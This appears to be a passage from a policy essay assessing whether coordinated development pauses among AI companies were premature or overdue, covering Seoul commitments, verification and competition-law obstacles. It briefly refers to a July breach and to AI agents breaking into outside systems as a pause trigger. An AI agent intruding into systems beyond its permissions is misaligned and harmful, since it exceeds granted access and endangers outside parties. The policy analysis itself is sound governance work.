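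Citations would add very little. When the British government launched its institute, it quoted Good's remark about science fiction, which would wrongly be included in a citation count as recognition of his paper. A hazard model would need other proposals from around 1970, including forgotten ones. Muehlhauser's timeline isn't a suitable source for these, because he compiled it in 2012 from ideas that had turned out to matter.

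### Coordinated pauses

The 2023 list includes coordinated pauses among AI developers "whenever they identify hazardous capabilities". Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a detailed version that year, in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some work, and the other developers would be notified and do the same until they had shown that it was safe to resume.

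Whether anyone has adopted this proposal depends on the criterion. If the companies' promises at Seoul in May 2024 to hold back models that were too risky count, adoption came within months of the list. But no company promised to stop because of a rival's model, and that commitment is what makes the proposal a coordinated one. By the stricter criterion in the table, no one has adopted it in three years. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 and Anthropic's postponed training run don't meet that criterion, because each company acted alone.

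The scheme needs tests that identify a hazardous capability clearly enough for rivals to act on the result. Anthropic could not make its own thresholds that clear. Companies that distrust one another would also need a way to check that the others had stopped, and probably some protection under competition law. Anthropic's failed attempt to set clear thresholds is the kind of evidence the rule requires, so the full scheme was probably premature in 2023. It may still be premature, since nobody has shown that the tests or the checks are good enough.

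A narrower version looks closer to ready. Developers could agree to pause whenever one company's agents break into outside systems, since a break-in is much easier to establish than a hazardous capability. Checking that rivals had stopped would remain difficult, but the embedded evaluators who began work in October and November 2026 could do some of it. If that is enough, the narrow version has been ready for only a few weeks and is neither premature nor overdue. If companies still have no agreement by the end of 2029, and nobody can name anything else that was missing, the proposal will have gone unadopted for longer than the allowance. It would then be overdue if a trial did some good.

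In response to the July breach, outside evaluation, a voluntary accord and an incident channel all advanced within months, but a joint pause did not, although it addresses the danger more directly. A policy window alone would not explain that difference. The missing prerequisites might explain it, and so might the burden on companies, since one that signed a pause agreement could have to stop training because of a failure at another laboratory. If reliable ways to check compliance appear and companies still refuse to sign, the burden will be the better explanation.
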